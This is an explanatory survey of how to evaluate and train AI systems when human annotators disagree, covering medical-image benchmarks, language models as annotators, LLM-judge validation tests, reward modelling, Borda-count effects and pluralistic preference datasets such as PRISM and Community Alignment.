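| Dataset | Prediction | Baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 7,036 replies rated 1 to 6 | Split | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 |
| | Individuals | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Irony, 18,778 replies in nine languages | Split | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 |
| | Individuals | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase, 500 pairs of questions rated −5 to 5 | Split | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 |
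| | Individuals | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference, the 500 VariErr pairs | Split | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 |
| | Individuals | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. Its makers trained a language model on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement, then on each of the competition's datasets. To predict how an annotator would label a new item, they filled the prompt with as many of that annotator's earlier labels as would fit, then added the item. They combined these individual predictions to get the split, as the other two leading teams did. By removing parts of the system, they found that the annotators' earlier labels improved performance a lot, while demographic information barely helped. The 40-plus extra datasets helped only with irony.

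The irony results show how hard it is to predict individual annotators' labels. The winning team got 28.9% of the labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The irony data had 506 annotators, while the paraphrase and inference data, where the gains were much larger, had only four each.

Those larger gains call for caution because the leading systems used the reasons that the four annotators had written for their labels. A reason can almost give away the label, as when an annotator writes that the first statement "gives no maximum". If a system saw the reasons for the test items, its score is weak evidence of how well it would predict labels for new text without such reasons.

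Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. For a platform whose filter has to work for new users, a test that included annotators left out of the training data would be more informative. Leonardelli and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### When the disagreeing annotators are experts

Medical questions often have an answer, but the people who label medical images can disagree about it. Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed comparing how much a model disagrees with experts with how much the experts disagree with each other. On two medical imaging tasks, their models did better by this measure than the best experts.

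A model can look better than a typical expert on this measure just by following the majority. In a simple version, where disagreement means giving a different yes-or-no answer, if experts split 60/40 on an image, two of them chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time, while a model that gives the majority's answer will disagree with 40% of them. The ratio is 0.40/0.48, or 0.83, and anything below 1 counts as better than a typical expert. If most of the experts have missed the same tumour, a model that also misses it gets a better ratio than one that finds it.

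In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) kept the uncertainty about the correct answer when they scored a classifier. Several dermatologists had looked at photographs of skin problems and ranked the conditions they considered likely, out of 419 possibilities. The usual practice was to merge these lists and treat the top condition as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities that could have produced the lists. They found the likeliest condition in each set and measured how often the classifier's three best guesses included it.

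In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) and melanoma (a dangerous cancer). Classifier A's three guesses included haemangioma but not melanoma, and classifier B's included both. If the merged label is haemangioma, both classifiers get full marks. Under the new method, B scored 99% or 100%, depending on the statistical model, and A scored 52% or 70%. A's lower score reflects its omission of melanoma, which could matter a great deal to the patient.

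The most likely condition was in significant doubt for at least a quarter of the photographs. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to about four percentage points depending on which plausible truth the researchers used, so a two-point lead on this dataset might not show that one classifier is better than another. When the researchers scored classifiers on matching the whole set of most likely conditions instead of only the first, accuracy dropped sharply and the ranking of the classifiers changed.

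The size of these effects depends on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. They have to express this trust as a number, and they say no value is obviously right. Their measure of certainty can also be high even when dermatologists disagree. If 1,000 dermatologists split 60/40, we can be almost sure which diagnosis is more popular, but the photograph is no easier to diagnose.

A simpler option is to report scores separately for easy and disputed cases. If experts agree with the majority label 60% of the time, another expert should score about 60%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for 500 chest x-rays. Five radiologists supplied the labels, and the study compared three other radiologists with four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The three radiologists'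 accuracy was 95% when the five were unanimous and 63% when they split three to two.

A bad model can therefore look good on disputed cases. When spotting devices such as tubes, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 on x-rays where the vote was unanimous, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 22 points behind. On x-rays where the vote split three to two, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76. Someone looking only at the disputed x-rays might conclude that the models were better than radiologists.

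Rare findings cause a similar problem with F1. If a finding is present in 1% of x-rays, someone who agrees with the majority label 90% of the time has an expected F1 of only 0.15, because false alarms on the other 99% far outnumber the real cases.

The gap between people and models doesn't always close on disputed cases. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) breaks down results by how far panels of three dermatologists agreed. In one dataset, other dermatologists scored 92% and the model 82% on unanimous cases, but they were about level (62% and 63%) when all three panel members differed. In a second dataset, the dermatologists still led by 73% to 62% when all three differed.

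### More items or more annotators

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could get one label for each of 1,000 comments, or five for each of 200. If the score is a simple average over labels, more comments are better. With N comments and K labels for each, the uncertainty in the average is roughly:

variance of the score = variance between comments / N + remaining variance / (N × K)

The first part shrinks as the developer adds comments, while the second depends only on the total number of labels. Suppose a model matches 80% of labels on average, and this rate varies between comments with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is then about 1.3 points with 1,000 comments and 1.8 points with 200.

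*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports experiments on ranking translation systems in which, on a fixed budget, collecting one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than collecting two ratings per document for half as many documents.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict it. In simulations based on seven datasets, comparisons between two models were sometimes most repeatable with as many as 100 responses per item, on fewer items. The results probably differ because the scores use different information. A score that depends on each comment's majority or split needs a good estimate for every comment, and adding more comments doesn't improve those estimates. For a comment that 60% of people would call toxic, the standard error of the observed share is 22 percentage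 points with five annotators, 10 with 25 and 5 with 100.

Both calculations are too optimistic if annotators bring the same habits to every comment. If ten strict people label everything, adding comments won't average out their strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) repeated such simulations, accounting for annotators' behaviour across items. The best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100 for the DICES chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset. Giving each batch of items to a separate team also increased the number of labels needed, because the teams differed.

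Most datasets have three to five labels per item. These can be enough to compare how well two models match people's answers on average, but they are far too few to estimate how people divide on any one item.

### Which measure suits which use

| What the developer needs | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that a fact or later event can check | Accuracy against that fact | The fact may be missing for some cases, such as refused loans |
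| Consistent use of a written rule | Accuracy against carefully checked labels | Users may reject the rule |
| One decision for everyone | Share of primary labels that the decision matches, reported next to the oracle's | The largest group dominates the score |
| A forecast of how people will divide | Cross-entropy with few annotators per item; Manhattan or Wasserstein distance with many | The split doesn't show who objects |
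| A filter for each reader | Error rate for each person, including people the model has never seen | A good average can hide people whom the filter serves badly |
| A comparison with experts | Accuracy at each level of expert agreement | The experts may share a mistake |

A platform that removes comments for everyone can use the gap between its model and the oracle to decide what to work on. If the model's decisions match 70% of primary labels and the oracle's match 73%, a better model can gain at most three points, and the platform would do more for its users by reconsidering the rule or offering personal filters. If the model matches only 55%, it should improve the model first.

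## Language models as annotators, and preferences as their training labels

A developer may need 25 or even 100 labels for a single comment to estimate how people's judgments of it vary, and few teams can pay for that many. A language model can produce a hundred labels in minutes for very little money. But when a question has no fixed answer, these labels are useful only if they resemble the ones people would have given, including their disagreements.

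### Thirteen models and three political scientists

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text used moral rhetoric. The three researchers, all PhD students, each labelled 100 texts per study without conferring. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts under the same instructions. The researchers agreed fairly well on half of the tasks and poorly on the other half:

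| | Seven tasks with better agreement | Seven tasks with worse agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected agreement among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| The same between models and people (without the oldest model) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' match with one person when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with one person when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

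The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They differed from people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about, and they disagreed with each other more on those texts too. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model and a person often disagree because the text or rule is ambiguous, not because the model made a mistake. When they rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with those people, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

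The human benchmark was low. The three annotators had no training in the tasks, and on one, recognising emotive rhetoric, they agreed no more than chance would predict. Trained annotators might have agreed more with each other than with the models.

A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that the models disagreed with each other less than people did on the harder tasks. On the seven tasks with better agreement, a random pair of people gave different labels to about 13% of texts, and a random pair of models to about 12%. On the other seven, the figures were about 25% for people and 15% for models. Some of the extra human disagreement may come from careless mistakes, but using the models to estimate how much people disagree would probably have given too low a figure.

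### Whether models reproduce the spread of human answers

Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, compared models' judgements with people's on language inference, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another. They varied a model's settings, used models of different sizes from one family, and pooled different models. Pools of models could produce splits in judgement similar to people's. But the models also made odd judgements of their own and disagreed in their own patterns, and their explanations varied less in style than people's did. The researchers therefore advise against treating models as drop-in replacements for people.

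Emotion labels were harder to reproduce. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using a set of 28 categories, and collected 40 answers per comment from each of four small or mid-sized models. To compare uncertainty, it tested whether the models' answers varied most on the comments where people disagreed most. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24. The models did best on emotions that people express in obvious words, such as gratitude, and badly on approval and realisation.

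An older, smaller model trained on human labels from the same dataset reached 0.47, though some of the test comments may have been in its training data, which would have made the task easier. No model could have reached 1, because each comment had only three to five human labels.

Asking a model the same question 40 times also measures how unsure the model is, which may differ from how people's answers split. A developer can instead ask the model what share of people would say yes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences. On items that annotators disagreed on, asking for the share gave the closer estimate in 98% of comparisons.

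They also compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason through problems that have checkable answers. On the divisive items, the reasoning models were closer than the chat models to people's split in only 18% of comparisons. Training that rewards one right answer may make a model worse at questions that have several. The models are from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

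Models can also disagree with each other more than people do. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), people who labelled descriptions of rituals had an average kappa of 0.57 with each other, while the models had only 0.23. A developer who relied on the models' disagreement would have greatly overestimated how much people disagreed.

Telling a model to imitate different people may not help much. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave models the writings of individual experts, including their dissertations, and asked them to label as those experts would, but the labels barely varied. Labels from different companies' models varied much more, though nobody designed those differences to match the ones between people.

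### Models as a guide to where people are needed

A developer can still use disagreement between models to decide which items people should look at. In the same study, the majority vote of three models became less accurate as the models disagreed more. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that, for harmful posts about US elections, models' majority labels matched crowdworkers' labels well in clearly defined categories and less well for satire.

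If some texts remain ambiguous, researchers can report a range. If 30 of 100 speeches are clearly negative, 50 clearly aren't and 20 are ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues would report that between 30% and 50% are negative. This avoids inventing a right answer for the 20 speeches, but somebody has to notice that they are ambiguous.

Another approach uses a model's probabilities to reduce the number of human labels needed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) kept the probability that a model gave to each category, then used a sample of human labels to correct the resulting statistics. Compared with keeping only the model's top answer, this required about 6% to 12% fewer human labels for media bias, 7% to 11% fewer for protest events and, depending on the model, 0% to 6% fewer for hate speech. Without the human labels, the probabilities were not consistently better than the top answers.

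### People who check a model's labels

Annotators tend to accept a model's suggested label if it looks plausible, which *The Consensus Trap* calls anchoring.

Suppose 60% of annotators would call the comment about voters toxic if they saw it without a suggested label, and half of those who disagree with a suggestion accept it anyway. If the model suggests "toxic", 80% will label the comment toxic. If it suggests "not toxic", only 30% will. In both cases the majority label matches the model's suggestion, and the dataset shows more agreement than the annotators would have reached without it.

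Anchored labels also inflate the model's score when a developer tests it against them. In this example, its apparent agreement with people rises from 60% to 80% if it suggested "toxic", and from 40% to 70% if it suggested "not toxic". A team can measure the effect by hiding the suggestion on a random sample of items, or avoid it by asking people for their labels before showing the suggestion. If nobody labels the items independently, ground truth becomes what Offenhuber calls self-referential, and a high score shows only that one model imitates another.

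### The alternative annotator test

Developers usually check a judge model, which rates other models' answers, by how often it matches the majority label. This number is hard to interpret because individual people don't always match the majority either.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a fairer comparison. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both that person's labels and the model's with everyone else's. The model wins if it agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as the person does, with a small margin allowed in its favour because it is cheaper. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

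This requires the same people to label every item, which crowdworkers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed the requirement:

1. Draw a random sample of items, and three human labels for each.
2. Measure the chance-corrected agreement among those labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the model's, and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if agreement stays within the allowed margin at least 95% of the time.

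By default, the margin lets disagreement grow by a tenth:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If people's agreement is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so agreement with the model included must stay above 0.34.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95 (47%), though trying several methods also gives more chances to pass by luck. The dataset mattered more than the model, with every model passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasiveness.

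One dataset of photographs also had reliable correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the test distinguished accurate models from inaccurate ones. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means less when labels are contested. In a simulation where a larger and a smaller group of annotators held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately for each group. On the DICES chatbot conversations, four models passed with all annotators together, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 overlapping demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. They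 may have predicted poorly what these annotators found unsafe, or the group may have supplied too few labels to show that the models were good enough.

In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, replacing a person with the model raised agreement. This is useful to a developer who wants one clear label, but it loses information about how people disagree. For developers who need that information, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much.

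The test also replaces only one label in three, so passing it is not evidence that a developer can safely replace all three with the same model's answers. Doing so would lose the independent readings that made the other two labels useful.

### When two answers are defensible

The tests above assume that each label fully captures the annotator's judgment. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that an annotator who must choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" may think both are reasonable. They call such tasks indeterminate.

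Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's joke. Thirty think only "toxic" is right, 30 think only "not toxic" is right, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 all choose "not toxic" when forced to pick, the labels split 70 to 30 and the gold label is "not toxic". Yet 70 people would have accepted "toxic". If the chatbot's company wants to hide jokes that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it should hide this one. A judge model that labels the joke "toxic" would support that decision but be marked wrong against the gold label.

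The forced labels can't show this, because they would be the same if 70 people firmly believed the joke was harmless. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when a task has no option for people who would accept more than one answer, nobody can recover those people's views from their forced choices, even if they never make mistakes.

To see how this could affect the choice of a judge, the researchers compared five models on existing toxicity labels. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so they had to assume what share of the people in that category would also have accepted "toxic". They then counted how often each judge made the same decision as people would, treating a comment as toxic if at least half would accept that label:

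| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5, the judge that best matched the majority | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% |
| 20% | 68% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 68% |
| 30% | 55% | Mistral Small, 84% |
| 40% | 42% | Mistral Small, 100% |

At 30%, the usual method picks a judge that does about 34% worse than the best one. In the final version of the paper, with 11 rating tasks and nine models, the largest loss was 31%.

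The table does not show that Mistral Small is a good judge in general. If we assume that nobody would accept both answers, it matched only 6% of decisions, yet it still scored best on a measure that compared all the answers people would accept. Nobody asked the annotators which answers they would accept, so the existing labels can't show which judge a company should use.

This can be remedied with little extra effort by letting annotators tick every answer they consider reasonable, or choose "maybe" if both are. In simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. By contrast, random human errors made fairly little difference to which judge came out best, because they affected every judge's score similarly.

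### How choices become a reward

Developers also use contested labels to train the chatbots themselves. An annotator sees two answers to the same request and chooses the one they think is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The usual reward model assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer:

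P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of A and B. If 60% of people choose A, the best-fitting gap, r(A) − r(B), is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If 90% choose A, it is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

A chatbot that only maximises the score gives answer A every time in both cases. The reward model has kept the information that 40% of people preferred B, but the chatbot doesn't use it.

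Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Suppose that model gave A and B equally often. With a penalty strength of 1, the ideal trained chatbot gives A 60% of the time, and with a strength of 0.1 it gives A 98% of the time. A developer who adjusts the penalty strength to improve training also decides how often the minority gets the answer it prefers. Even at 60%, the chatbot picks its answer at random, so people who prefer B are no more likely than anyone else to receive it.

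A 60/40 split may not reflect firm preferences. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes a pilot study in which annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently, so the researchers switched to asking whether each reply was reasonable. A developer could ask that question before asking for a preference, to avoid training a chatbot on choices that are partly random.

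### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. Examples include an annotator's religion or income, or whether the instructions asked for the most helpful or the least harmful answer.

They proved that an ordinary reward model then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it wins against the others on average. The following example shows how this can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

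| Answer | Wins against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

If annotators see each pair equally often, the reward model scores B highest, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, it would score A higher than B.

B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer probably didn't intend to hold this kind of vote, or realise that adding a poor third answer could change the winner. The choices also don't record how strongly people feel. If six people slightly prefer an answer that seriously harms the other four, the labels are the same as if all ten had only a mild preference.

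Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the example, A beats B as often as it beats C, even though everyone prefers B to C. A single score for A can't explain this, but a wide range can, because A can then score above both or below both. The method can therefore detect that A is divisive without information about who the annotators are.

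A developer can then choose cautiously. Suppose answer X has an average score of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and answer Y has an average of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary system picks X because its average is higher. A cautious system compares the 10th percentiles, which are about −0.1 for X and 0.7 for Y if the scores are normally distributed, and picks Y. The researchers tested this on data that mixed choices about helpfulness with choices about harmlessness. The cautious system was less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

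The method can detect disagreement without identifying who disagrees. Being cautious about the worst reactions also favours bland answers. If 95% of people would benefit from frank medical information and 5% would be upset by it, this caution could mean withholding it from everyone.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

To learn who prefers what, developers need to know more about the annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples designed to represent the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. In some conversations they could discuss anything they liked, and in others they discussed their values or a controversial topic.

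People from different backgrounds raised different subjects and preferred different models. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting various groups choose one existing model for everybody, rather than using the ratings to train a new chatbot. Both the choice and other people's satisfaction with it depended on who had been asked. PRISM's main weakness as a global sample is that almost all the conversations were in English.

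Even a representative group can express preferences only between the answers it is shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 leading models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. If someone wants advice that gives weight to tradition but both answers they are shown put personal freedom first, their choice may reveal only which answer they found better written.

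Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted a model to write sets of answers that differed in the values they expressed. Chatbots trained on people's choices among these answers learned their differing preferences better than chatbots trained on choices among the usual, similar answers. The researchers then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the five countries. These comparisons show what people prefer when offered a contrast, which may be more than they would ask for in ordinary use.

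If a developer merges all the choices in either dataset into one reward, a chatbot trained on that reward will still favour the answers that win most often. This would happen even with a perfectly representative sample. The minority benefits only if the developer also uses the information about who chose which answer.

### A common standard for a general assistant

Many people would object that an assistant used by everyone needs common standards. It should give the same account of a vaccine's side effects to someone who distrusts vaccines as to someone who doesn't. It also shouldn't help a user harass someone just because similar users tend to approve. An assistant that guessed users' politics and adjusted its answers would be hard to hold to account, since different people would see different answers.

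This is a good objection when the question is factual or the answer could harm others. Preference labels are a poor way to settle either kind of case, even when a large majority agrees. A developer can check the facts, and someone has to set the limits on harm and defend them.

The objection is much weaker when the question is how to tell a religious parent about leaving the faith, or how blunt a reply should be. One user's answer does little harm to other users, and a "common standard" may just be the taste of the largest group of annotators. The assistant can follow what the user has asked for instead of guessing their preferences from their age or nationality.

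A chatbot needs a default answer for people who have stated no preference. On a contested question, the default could explain the main positions and why people hold them. Annotators can teach the chatbot to answer this way only if some of the answers they choose between do so.
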